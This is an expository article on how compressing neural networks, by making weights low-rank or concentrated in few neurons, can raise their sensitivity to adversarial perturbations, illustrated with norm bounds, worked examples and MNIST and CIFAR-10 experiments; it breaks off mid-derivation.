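# How structured and spectral compression can make neural networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples

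## Adversarial examples, matrix norms and compression

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which training sets, and then applies a simple non-linear step. An image classifier takes in pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, which take up memory and computing time, so engineers compress these networks by deleting weights or by replacing large matrices with smaller ones.

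Networks also make errors on inputs that someone has altered very slightly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) drew attention to this problem by showing that a small change to an input can produce a large change in the last layer's output. Compression may make this worse. A network is easy to compress when a few neurons, or a few directions in its weight matrices, account for most of the weights' total magnitude. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that this concentration also creates a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can exploit. Some earlier studies found that sparser networks resist attacks better, while others found that the effect depends on the kind and degree of compression and on the attack.

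### Attacks within a size limit

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen within a fixed size limit, that makes a model err. Two measures of size are common. The l2 length of a change is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity length is the largest change to any single entry. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an l2 length of about 1.74.

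Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across the inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear score, a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the rise is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though the l-infinity limit stays at ε. In the paper's test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the test images at ε = 0.25.

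Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack with perturbations of a given size. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Four attacks recur in the literature on compression.

- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes how the model's loss (its measure of error) changes with each input value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method is exact for a linear two-class model, but on deeper networks it underestimates the worst case, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes.
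- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and moves the input back inside the size limit whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better.
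- **AutoPGD** removes the need to choose a step size by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far.
- **AutoAttack**, from the same paper, combines two versions of AutoPGD with two older attacks, one of which (Square Attack) uses no gradients at all. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. It is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

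Developers also use PGD for adversarial training. At each step, they generate new attacks on the training inputs and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

Attack sizes differ between experiments, often within one paper. Barsbey and colleagues use limits of 8/255 (l-infinity) and 0.5 (l2) for networks adversarially trained from the start. For ordinarily trained networks, they use a quarter of those limits so that differences between models remain visible. Robust accuracies from the two settings are therefore not comparable.

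### Measuring a matrix

How much a layer can amplify a perturbation depends on the layer's matrix. For example, the matrix with first row (3, 4) and second row (0, 0) maps the input (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁ + 4x₂, 0).

An operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, for a chosen way of measuring length. The operator norm for l2 length is called the spectral norm. For a matrix with the single row (3, 4), the worst input of l2 length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), so the spectral norm is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For l-infinity length, the worst input of length 1 is (1, 1), so the norm is 3 + 4 = 7. This norm is called the row-sum norm because it always equals the largest sum of absolute weights in one row. It is the many-output version of the quantity that Goodfellow and colleagues found for a single linear score.

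The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here √(9 + 16) = 5.

Singular values connect the Frobenius and spectral norms. One can write any matrix W as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the v's are input directions at right angles to one another, the u's are output directions at right angles to one another, and each singular value σ is the factor by which W stretches an input along the matching v. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values, so the spectral norm can never exceed it, and the two are equal only when a single singular value holds everything. That is the case for the example, whose singular values are 5 and 0.

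If the 4 moves down to the second row, the weights are still the same numbers, so the Frobenius norm does not change, but the other two norms do.

| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Row-sum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (0, 0) | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | 4, 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Putting both weights in one row raises the worst-case stretch from 4 to 5 in l2 length, and from 4 to 7 in l-infinity length. This is a minimal example of how compressibility is suspected to make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and Barsbey and colleagues extend it to bounds for whole networks.

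### From one layer to a network

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. It is the smallest K for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ holds for every x and y. For a linear layer, K is the operator norm of the layer's weight matrix.

Most of the networks in question use ReLU as their non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its own constant is 1. For a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the bound follows in three steps:

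1. The fixed offset b₂ cancels in the difference, so ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖ReLU(W₁x + b₁) − ReLU(W₁y + b₁)‖.
2. ReLU does not increase distances and b₁ cancels too, so the last factor is at most ‖W₁(x − y)‖.
3. That in turn is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − y‖. Hence K ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

Each additional layer multiplies the bound by that layer's norm. The argument works for both the spectral norm and the row-sum norm. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the resulting constant can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers with a norm of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

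Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain a step called self-attention, which weighs each word of a text against the others. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because the amount it can stretch a change in the input grows with the size of the input. Its Lipschitz constant can be bounded only within a limited region of inputs.

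Even for plain ReLU networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. The two are equal only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLU in between leaves it intact. This matching of directions is called interlayer alignment. For example, suppose the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) is followed by a layer with the single row (0, 5), which reads only the second coordinate. The product of the spectral norms is 25, but the second coordinate is always zero, so the combined function never changes.

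Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on networks with two inputs, small enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. The product bound was 33 for four layers, where grid search gave about 6.6, and 19,248 for ten layers, where grid search gave about 17. They also showed that if each layer had one dominant singular value and the directions of successive layers were random, every ReLU step would reduce the constant by a factor of about π. Trained layers are not independent in this way, so π per step is at best a guide. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the product remains the usual choice for large networks because it takes little computation.

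Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact l2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large network unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this result to other norms, including l-infinity. For networks with three or more layers, even approximating the constant within a fixed factor is NP-hard. For small networks, Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute exact l1 and l-infinity constants with an optimisation method whose running time can grow exponentially.

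### Margins and the scale of the weights

A large stretch changes a prediction only if it is large compared with the lead of the winning class. The margin is the gap between a model's score for the right class and its highest score for another class. Write h(x) for the score of the right class minus the score of one rival, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of h. For any perturbation a,

h(x + a) ≥ h(x) − K‖a‖.

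The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖a‖ is below h(x)/K, so the rival's score cannot exceed the predicted class's score. If the same K is valid for every rival, no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by K can change the prediction. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever method the attacker uses.

The example matrix can serve as a two-class classifier with scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 0. At the input (1, 1), the margin is 7. The score difference has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the l2 norm and 7 in the l-infinity norm, so the prediction is safe within an l2 distance of 7/5 = 1.4 and an l-infinity distance of 7/7 = 1. Both radii are exact, since a perturbation of either size can make the scores tie. For example, subtracting 1 from each coordinate gives (0, 0), where both scores are 0.

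Often the only available constant is for the whole vector of scores. Luo and colleagues' general theorem then divides the radius by a further √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity, because two scores can move towards each other at once. In the example, this lowers the l2 radius from 1.4 to 0.99, although the classifier is the same.

Multiplying the last layer of a classifier by 10, including its offsets, makes every score and the Lipschitz constant ten times as large. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every input, so no decision changes, even on adversarial inputs. In the example, the constant goes from 5 to 50 and the margin from 7 to 70, so the safe radius is still 1.4.

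A Lipschitz constant therefore means little by itself. Comparing two networks requires either their margins or a fixed scale for their weights. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) addresses the same problem in studying how well networks perform on new data. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, so the paper divides the product by the margin. Barsbey and colleagues instead control for the scale of the weights. They pair every measure of how concentrated a layer's weights are with the Frobenius norm, because concentration does not depend on scale.

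Large scores can also make an attack fail. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities computed from the model's scores. When the scores are very large, the highest probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Dividing its scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but let PGD find many more errors. One of the two AutoPGD versions in AutoAttack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Robust accuracy measured with plain PGD is therefore somewhat less reliable when compression may also have changed the size of the scores.

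### Ways of compressing a network

Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters. Removing a neuron deletes one row of its layer's matrix and makes one column of the next matrix redundant, so both matrices shrink and the network runs faster. In image networks, structured pruning usually removes filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image. Each filter can be flattened into one row of its layer's matrix.

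Unstructured pruning removes small individual weights. It leaves a matrix of the original shape with zeros scattered through it, which saves storage but speeds up computation only with suitable software or hardware.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a 1,000-by-50 matrix and a 50-by-1,000 matrix together have 100,000. Their product has at most 50 nonzero singular values. Developers can fix this form before training or derive it from a trained matrix by truncation, which keeps the k largest singular values with their directions and sets the rest to zero. For example, truncating the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) to one singular value replaces the 3 with 0, which lowers the Frobenius norm from 5 to 4 but leaves the spectral norm at 4.

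A network can be compressible before anyone compresses it. A layer has high neuron compressibility if a few rows of its weight matrix account for most of the matrix's magnitude, and high spectral compressibility if a few singular values do. Developers encourage either kind with a penalty during training, which leaves the network full-sized. Group lasso, for example, penalises the sum of the lengths of the rows, which drives whole rows towards zero, and nuclear norm regularisation does the same to singular values.

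The compression step then deletes the weak rows or singular values. Many developers fine-tune the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy, which changes the remaining weights. If an experiment measures robust accuracy only after applying a penalty, pruning and fine-tuning, any of those three steps may have caused a drop. Barsbey and colleagues mostly compare networks that differ in compressibility but have not yet been pruned, which rules out deletion and fine-tuning as the cause.

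## A small digit classifier trained to be nearly low-rank

Barsbey and colleagues, who published their paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, begin with about the simplest network in which concentration could matter. It classifies MNIST digits. A matrix W maps the 784 pixel values of an image x to 400 hidden units, and after a ReLU step a second matrix C turns the 400 results into ten scores. The network has no offsets, so its scores are

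f(x) = C ReLU(Wx).

The researchers trained versions of this network that differ in how strongly a few singular values dominate W, and then attacked them.

### Concentrating the weights without shrinking them

To make W nearly low-rank, they added a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant α times the sum of W's singular values. With α = 0, training is ordinary. A larger α increases the penalty for keeping many singular values large.

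However, training can lower the penalty either by concentrating the weight in a few singular values or by shrinking all of them together. Shrinking them need not change the network's scores, because halving W and doubling C halves the penalty and leaves every score the same. A penalised network could therefore have a much smaller spectral norm without being more robust.

Barsbey and colleagues prevented this by rescaling W at every training step to keep its Frobenius norm at a fixed value F. The sum of the 400 singular values then ranges from F, when only one is nonzero, to 20F, when all are equal, so it can fall only if the singular values become more concentrated. When they later used a penalty without this rescaling on a larger image classifier, very weak penalties raised robust accuracy slightly and stronger ones lowered it. They describe this as a tug-of-war between smaller weights and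 greater concentration.

The reset applies only to W. Training can still change C, so networks with different values of α may also differ in how their last layer uses the hidden units.

### How one layer amplifies a perturbation

An attacker replaces x with x + a. Since W(x + a) = Wx + Wa, the perturbation adds Wa to the layer's output for the clean image. In terms of the singular values,

Wa = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

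Here vᵢᵀa measures how much of a lies along the input direction vᵢ. If a has length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between a and vᵢ, written cᵢ below. Because the u's are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖Wa‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

The squared cosines add up to at most 1, so the attacker reaches the spectral norm σ₁ by putting the whole perturbation along v₁.

Two layers with four inputs each can both have a Frobenius norm of 2 even if one has four equal singular values and the other has one large value and three small ones.

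| Singular values | Worst-case amplification | Root-mean-square amplification of a random direction | Median amplification of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.97, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.97 | 1 | 0.82 |

The worst-case stretch nearly doubles, but the root-mean-square stretch stays the same. A random direction in four dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/4 with each v, so the average of ‖Wa‖² is a quarter of the sum of the squared singular values. That sum is the squared Frobenius norm, which is 4 for both layers. Random noise therefore does not reveal the weakness. It can make the concentrated layer look safer, since most random directions lie far from v₁ and the layer scales half of all directions by a factor of less than 0.82.

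With more inputs, the gap can be much wider. For a matrix with 784 inputs and Frobenius norm F, the root-mean-square amplification of a random direction is F/28. The worst-case amplification is F/20 if the matrix has 400 equal non-zero singular values and F if it has only one, so concentrating the same norm in fewer singular values can raise the worst case up to twentyfold without changing the average. *JIVE* (2026) describes a similar effect in image generators, in which random changes barely alter the final image because much of their length falls along directions with small singular values.

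A larger Wa does not by itself mean that the attack succeeds, because the clean image passes through the same layer. Suppose the image has length 10 and lies equally along all four v's, while the perturbation has length 1 and lies along v₁. Wx has length 10 in both layers, and the perturbation changes it by 10% in the even layer and by about 20% in the concentrated one. But if the image lies entirely along v₁, the concentrated layer amplifies it by 1.97 as well, and the change is 10% in both. Concentration helps the attacker only to the extent that perturbations line up with the strong directions better than images do. Training may well line up images with those directions too, since a nearly low-rank layer has few other directions for passing information, so whether the attacker gains on balance has to be measured.

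### What happened as the penalty grew

In the MNIST experiment, a larger α concentrated the singular values of W as intended. It also made the network easier to compress, because the more heavily penalised networks kept their accuracy when the researchers removed a larger share of the singular values. But robust accuracy fell steeply as α rose.

To find out why, Barsbey and colleagues measured how closely each perturbation aligned with the leading v's and how much it changed the representation, meaning the 400 numbers that come out of the ReLU step. They calculated the relative change as ‖z′ − z‖/‖z‖, where z is the representation of the clean image and z′ is that of the attacked one. Both the alignment and the relative change grew with the penalty. The growth in relative change is more informative, because dividing by ‖z‖ accounts for any extra amplification of the clean image.

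They also plotted the decision boundaries around one image for an ordinary network and a nearly low-rank one, then attacked both with perturbations limited to the same size. The attacked image stayed on the correct side of the boundary in the ordinary network. In the nearly low-rank network, the boundaries were much closer to the image, and the perturbation moved it across.

The appendix repeats the comparison on CIFAR-10, again with 400 hidden units. One network had no penalty and the other had α = 0.05. For 100 attacked images, the researchers computed the cosine between each perturbation and each of the 20 leading v's. A random perturbation of the 3,072 inputs would have a cosine of only about 0.018 with any one v. The 100 attacks together used all 20 directions in the unpenalised network but concentrated on a few in the penalised one. The relative change was also larger in the penalised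 network, both before and after ReLU.

Alignment alone would be weak evidence, because robust networks can show it too. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured alignment on 2,000 test images, using the direction to which the whole network is most sensitive around each image instead of one layer's v₁. Perturbations aligned more closely with that direction in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. An attacker uses the most sensitive direction available, even if the network is not very sensitive to it. In the experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, the case for the mechanism therefore depends on alignment, relative change and robust accuracy all moving as predicted.

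### Why different attacks end up in the same directions

In this network, the gradient that PGD follows has a simple form. Let q be the vector that describes how the loss changes with each of the 400 values in Wx. Then the gradient with respect to x is

Wᵀq = σ₁(u₁ᵀq)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ᵀq)v₂ + …

Each direction vᵢ contributes to the gradient in proportion to its singular value, so a concentrated layer tilts the gradient towards v₁ from the start of the attack. In the four-value example, if the loss is equally sensitive to all four output directions, the gradient's cosine with v₁ is 0.5 in the even layer and 0.985 in the concentrated one. In the concentrated layer, a single l2 gradient step would already be almost the worst case. The tilt would be weaker if the loss hardly depended on u₁, because a large Wa helps the attack only when C passes it on to the scores.

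Barsbey and colleagues followed PGD step by step on one image in a compressible network. By the sixth step, the perturbation had aligned with v₁.

They also traced NES, an attack that uses a model's scores but not its weights. At each step, NES adds many small random changes to the image, records the loss for each, and averages the changes, weighting each by its loss. To a first approximation, a random change r alters the loss by the dot product of r and the gradient. Changes that point along the gradient therefore count more in the average, while their components in other directions tend to cancel. The average is a noisy estimate of the gradient that PGD computes exactly, with the same tilt towards v₁.

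Random noise is thus useful to an attacker who can measure its effects, even though a single random perturbation is nearly harmless. But the attack takes many queries. With 3,072 inputs and 100 random changes per step, the estimated gradient would have a cosine of only about 0.18 with the true gradient, so the attack would need many steps for the errors to average out. In the example that Barsbey and colleagues traced, NES took about 200 steps to reach the vulnerable directions, though a typical image may need more or fewer. The traces suggest that hiding a compressed model's weights would slow an attacker down without removing the weakness.

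### Low-dimensional attacks on ordinary networks

Several recent papers report that adversarial perturbations are nearly low-rank even in uncompressed networks. If so, attacks that concentrate on a few directions might be normal, and the comparison above would need a different explanation. However, the papers use "low-rank" in two senses, and only one concerns the network's sensitive directions.

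One sense of "low-rank" treats the perturbation as a picture, in which each colour channel is a matrix with its own singular values. Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, observed that PGD often changes mainly a part of the original image's singular values. They built a version of PGD restricted to low-rank pictures, which often did as well as the standard attack with much less memory. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, tested the idea more widely, using 1,000 images for each combination of attack and model. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and about 80% for a collection of bird pictures. The pattern also held for an adversarially trained model. When they rebuilt perturbations from the top 20% of their singular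 values, the median l2 length was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. *SRAP* (2026), which uses perturbations to protect photographs from face-swapping software, compares the singular values of a PGD perturbation with those of a copy with its pixels shuffled. Shuffling keeps the pixel values but destroys their arrangement, so the comparison tests for structure in the picture.

None of this measures alignment with a layer's singular directions. Imagine a digit classifier whose first layer responds only to the total brightness along the diagonal of a 28-by-28 image. Brightening those 28 pixels equally gives a perturbation that has a cosine of 1 with v₁, the layer's top singular direction, but has rank 28 as a picture, the highest possible. Brightening the whole image equally gives a picture of rank 1, whose cosine with v₁ is only 0.19. A perturbation's rank as a picture therefore doesn't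 show whether it aligns with the direction to which the layer is most sensitive.

The other sense does concern the network. Liu and colleagues describe its behaviour near an image x by a matrix J, which has one row per class and gives the change in each score for a small change in the input. Let m be the margin over the nearest rival, and let w be the rival's row of J minus the right class's row. If the network is close to linear around x, a perturbation a makes the rival catch up once wᵀa reaches m. The shortest such perturbation is

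a = (m/‖w‖²)w,

which is a combination of two rows of J. For any one image, the shortest attacks on all rival classes therefore lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For MNIST, that is ten dimensions out of 784, compressed or not. The argument concerns l2 length. An l-infinity attack that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry can leave this space.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) also found a few sensitive directions in ordinary MNIST networks. They derived these directions from the networks' weights and the units that each image activates. Removing the directions from adversarial perturbations cut the attacks' success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing equally many random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The sensitive directions belong to the whole network, so they need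 not match the leading v's of any one layer.

Networks can also be fragile without weight compression. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with d inputs may withstand perturbations only 1/√d as large as the best possible classifier can. For the 784 inputs of MNIST, that is 1/28. The "compression" in the title is of the features a network uses to make its decision, and it can occur in a network with all its weights in place. Some attacks also seem to work by weakening the image's own signal. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on models that take both images and text shifted internal representations towards directions with small singular values.

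Weight compression can increase the overlap between the sensitive directions of different images. In the one-layer network, J equals CDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that the image activates and a 0 for the others. D changes from image to image, so each image has its own ten-dimensional space of shortest attacks. But every row of J is a combination of the same v's, weighted by the same singular values. If a few singular values dominate W, the spaces for different images concentrate around the same few v's. This fits the CIFAR-10 comparison, where 100 attacks spread over 20 directions in the ordinary network but were concentrated in a few in the penalised one.

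Ordinary networks also have some overlap. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used the singular vectors of hidden layers' responses to build universal perturbations, each a single change that causes errors on many images. Using only 64 images, they changed the predictions on more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images.

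## A two-layer network whose robustness bound can be computed

Barsbey and colleagues derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks with several hidden layers. The bound depends on each layer's overall size, its compressibility, and how well neighbouring layers align. They compute it for a family of small digit classifiers and compare it with the damage that attacks do.

### A definition of compressibility

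Take a vector θ, keep its k entries of largest magnitude, set the others to zero, and call the result θₖ. The vector θ is (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖θ − θₖ‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε.

Here q sets the measure of length, which is the sum of absolute values for q = 1 and ordinary length for q = 2. A small ε means k entries hold nearly all of the length. In the derivations below, ε is exactly the share the deletion removes, so the two sides are equal.

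The definition works for any list of numbers. It measures spectral compressibility when the list contains a layer's singular values, and neuron compressibility when the list contains the sum of absolute weights in each row.

However, ε does not show how the k largest entries compare with one another. Barsbey and colleagues illustrate this with the vectors (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). The entries of each add up to 14, and keeping two of them discards 2, so both vectors have ε = 1/7 for q = 1 and k = 2. To tell them apart, the researchers define the spread β by

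|θₖ| = (1 − β)|θ₁|,

with the entries sorted by magnitude. The spread is 0.8 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

The difference matters if these numbers are singular values. A matrix's spectral norm can be at most its Frobenius norm. With singular values 10, 2, 1 and 1, the Frobenius norm is 10.3 and the spectral norm is 10, or 97% of that limit. With 6, 6, 1 and 1, the Frobenius norm is 8.6 and the spectral norm is 6, or 70% of the limit. If both matrices are rescaled to the same Frobenius norm, the first has a worst-case stretch about 1.4 times that of the second, even though k and ε are the same.

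### An upper bound on the spectral norm

Let W be an h-by-h matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₕ. The bound takes three steps.

1. Each of the k largest singular values is at least σₖ, which equals (1 − β)σ₁. Their sum is therefore at least k(1 − β)σ₁.
2. By the definition of ε, the same sum equals (1 − ε)(σ₁ + … + σₕ). Hence σ₁ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (σ₁ + … + σₕ)/k.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of h numbers is at most √h times the square root of the sum of their squares. For singular values, that square root is the Frobenius norm.

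Together these give

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · √h/k · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. Everything in front of ‖W‖_F describes the structure of the layer and is independent of scale.

The three measures of structure affect the bound by very different amounts. Lowering k from 100 to 10 raises it tenfold, and increasing β from 0 to 0.8 raises it fivefold, but halving ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by only 12.5%.

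For the two example vectors, with h = 4 and k = 2, the bound is 4.29 times the Frobenius norm for (10, 2, 1, 1) and 0.86 times the Frobenius norm for (6, 6, 1, 1). The actual spectral norms are 0.97 and 0.70 times the Frobenius norm. The bound ranks the two matrices correctly, but it is useless as an estimate for the first because a spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

Part of the excess comes from the analyst's choice of k. Step 1 replaces each of the k largest values with the smallest of them, so it loses nothing at k = 1 and may lose a lot at larger k. For (10, 2, 1, 1), the bound falls from 4.29 to 1.43 times the Frobenius norm when k goes from 2 to 1. Comparing the bounds of two networks therefore requires choosing k by the same rule for both.

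### The version for rows

The row-sum norm is the largest entry in the list ν₁ ≥ ν₂ ≥ … of the rows' absolute sums. Steps 1 and 2 apply to this list unchanged, with k, ε and β now measured on the rows:

ν₁ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (ν₁ + … + νₕ)/k.

It remains to bound the sum of all the absolute weights by the Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues assume that each row w is itself compressible, meaning that all but its kᵣ largest weights (in absolute value) together have ℓ₂ norm εᵣ‖w‖₂. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute values of the kᵣ largest weights sum to at most √kᵣ‖w‖₂. There are at most h other weights, so their absolute values sum to at most √h·εᵣ‖w‖₂. The row's absolute sum is therefore at most (√kᵣ + √h·εᵣ)‖w‖₂.

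Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, now over the h rows, shows that the row lengths add up to at most √h‖W‖_F. The result is

‖W‖_∞ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√(h·kᵣ) + h·εᵣ)/k · ‖W‖_F,

where ‖W‖_∞ is the row-sum norm. The published proof applies the middle step to the list of row lengths instead of to each row, which does not match the theorem's assumption. The row-by-row argument does match it and leads to the same formula.

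Concentrating the weight in a few rows lowers k and raises this bound, but leaving only a few large weights in each row lowers kᵣ and reduces the bound. For h = 300, the factor √(h·kᵣ), which the spectral bound lacks, is 300 if every row is dense and about 95 if every row has only 30 nonzero weights. Unstructured pruning could therefore offset some of the harm structured pruning does to l-infinity robustness.

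### Lower bounds

An upper bound on the norm can rise while the norm stays the same, so neither formula shows that compression makes a layer more sensitive. Showing that requires a lower bound on the norm.

For the spectral norm, split the squared Frobenius norm into two parts. The squares of the k largest singular values add up to at most kσ₁². The squares of the others add up to at most the square of their sum, which is ε²(σ₁ + … + σₕ)², and by Cauchy–Schwarz this is at most hε²‖W‖_F². Rearranging gives

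‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/√h. For a layer of width 300, the discarded singular values must make up less than 6% of the total. If the matrix has rank exactly k (only k singular values are nonzero), then ε = 0 and the spectral norm is at least ‖W‖_F/√k. No training method can reduce the spectral norm of a rank-k layer below this value without also shrinking its Frobenius norm.

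For rows, the k largest absolute sums add up to (1 − ε) times the total and to at most kν₁. The total of the absolute weights is at least the Frobenius norm, so

‖W‖_∞ ≥ (1 − ε)/k · ‖W‖_F.

If exactly k rows are nonzero, a shorter argument gives a larger lower bound. The longest row has a Euclidean norm of at least ‖W‖_F/√k, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries is at least as large as that norm.

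The table shows the spectral bounds for a matrix of width 300 with Frobenius norm 1 and equal nonzero singular values, with k set to the rank.

| Rank | Lower bound | True spectral norm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1.73 |

As the rank falls from 300 to 10, the true norm grows by a factor of about 5.5 and the upper bound by a factor of 30. At rank 10, the upper bound is weaker than the trivial limit of 1. The excess comes from step 3, which allows for 300 singular values when only ten are nonzero. Counting only those ten would give the exact value.

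Spread among the singular values can distort the upper bound even more. Suppose nine of the ten are equal and the last is one-tenth as large. The spectral norm is then 0.333, only 5% higher than with ten equal values, but β is 0.9, which raises the upper bound from 1.73 to 17.3.

The lower bound is therefore the better evidence that compression can be harmful, but it implies an increase in a layer's norm only if it exceeds the norm the layer would otherwise have had. A layer with 300 equal singular values and a Frobenius norm of 1 has a spectral norm of 0.058, so reducing it to rank 10 at the same Frobenius norm must make it at least 5.5 times as sensitive. But if a layer with the same Frobenius norm already has a dominant singular value of 0.4, a rank-10 replacement could be less sensitive, with a spectral norm as low as 0.316. How much compression increases sensitivity in practice depends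 on how uneven the singular values were beforehand.

Neuron compression also raises the lower bound on the spectral norm, because a matrix with k nonzero rows has rank at most k. Spectral compression, however, doesn't necessarily concentrate weight in a few rows. In a 300-by-300 matrix where every weight is 1/300, all rows are equally large, yet the matrix has rank 1 and the maximum spectral norm of 1. Barsbey and colleagues started from random matrices and adjusted the weights to increase either the row-sum norm or the spectral norm while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. On average over ten runs, both norms rose whichever one they optimised. Maximising the row-sum norm moved all the weight into a single row, and maximising the spectral norm produced a matrix of rank 1. This suggests that structured compression may weaken a network against both l2 and l-infinity attacks, although directly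 optimised matrices are an extreme case.

### When strong directions meet

Interlayer alignment can change a network's Lipschitz constant a great deal. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies one coordinate by 4 and the other by 0.5. A second layer can have the same two singular values in either order:

| Second layer | Effect of both layers on the two coordinates | Lipschitz constant | Product of spectral norms |
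|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 4 and 0.5 | 16 and 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| Multiplies by 0.5 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 16 |

In the first row, the two layers' strong directions match, so their amplification accumulates. In the second row, the strong directions are orthogonal, and each layer largely offsets the other's uneven amplification. The product of spectral norms is the same for both networks, although the first is eight times as sensitive as the second.

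To account for this, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the product by an alignment factor for each pair of neighbouring layers. Let U hold the first layer's k strongest output directions and Σ its k largest singular values, and let V′ and Σ′ hold the next layer's k strongest input directions and its k largest singular values. Then

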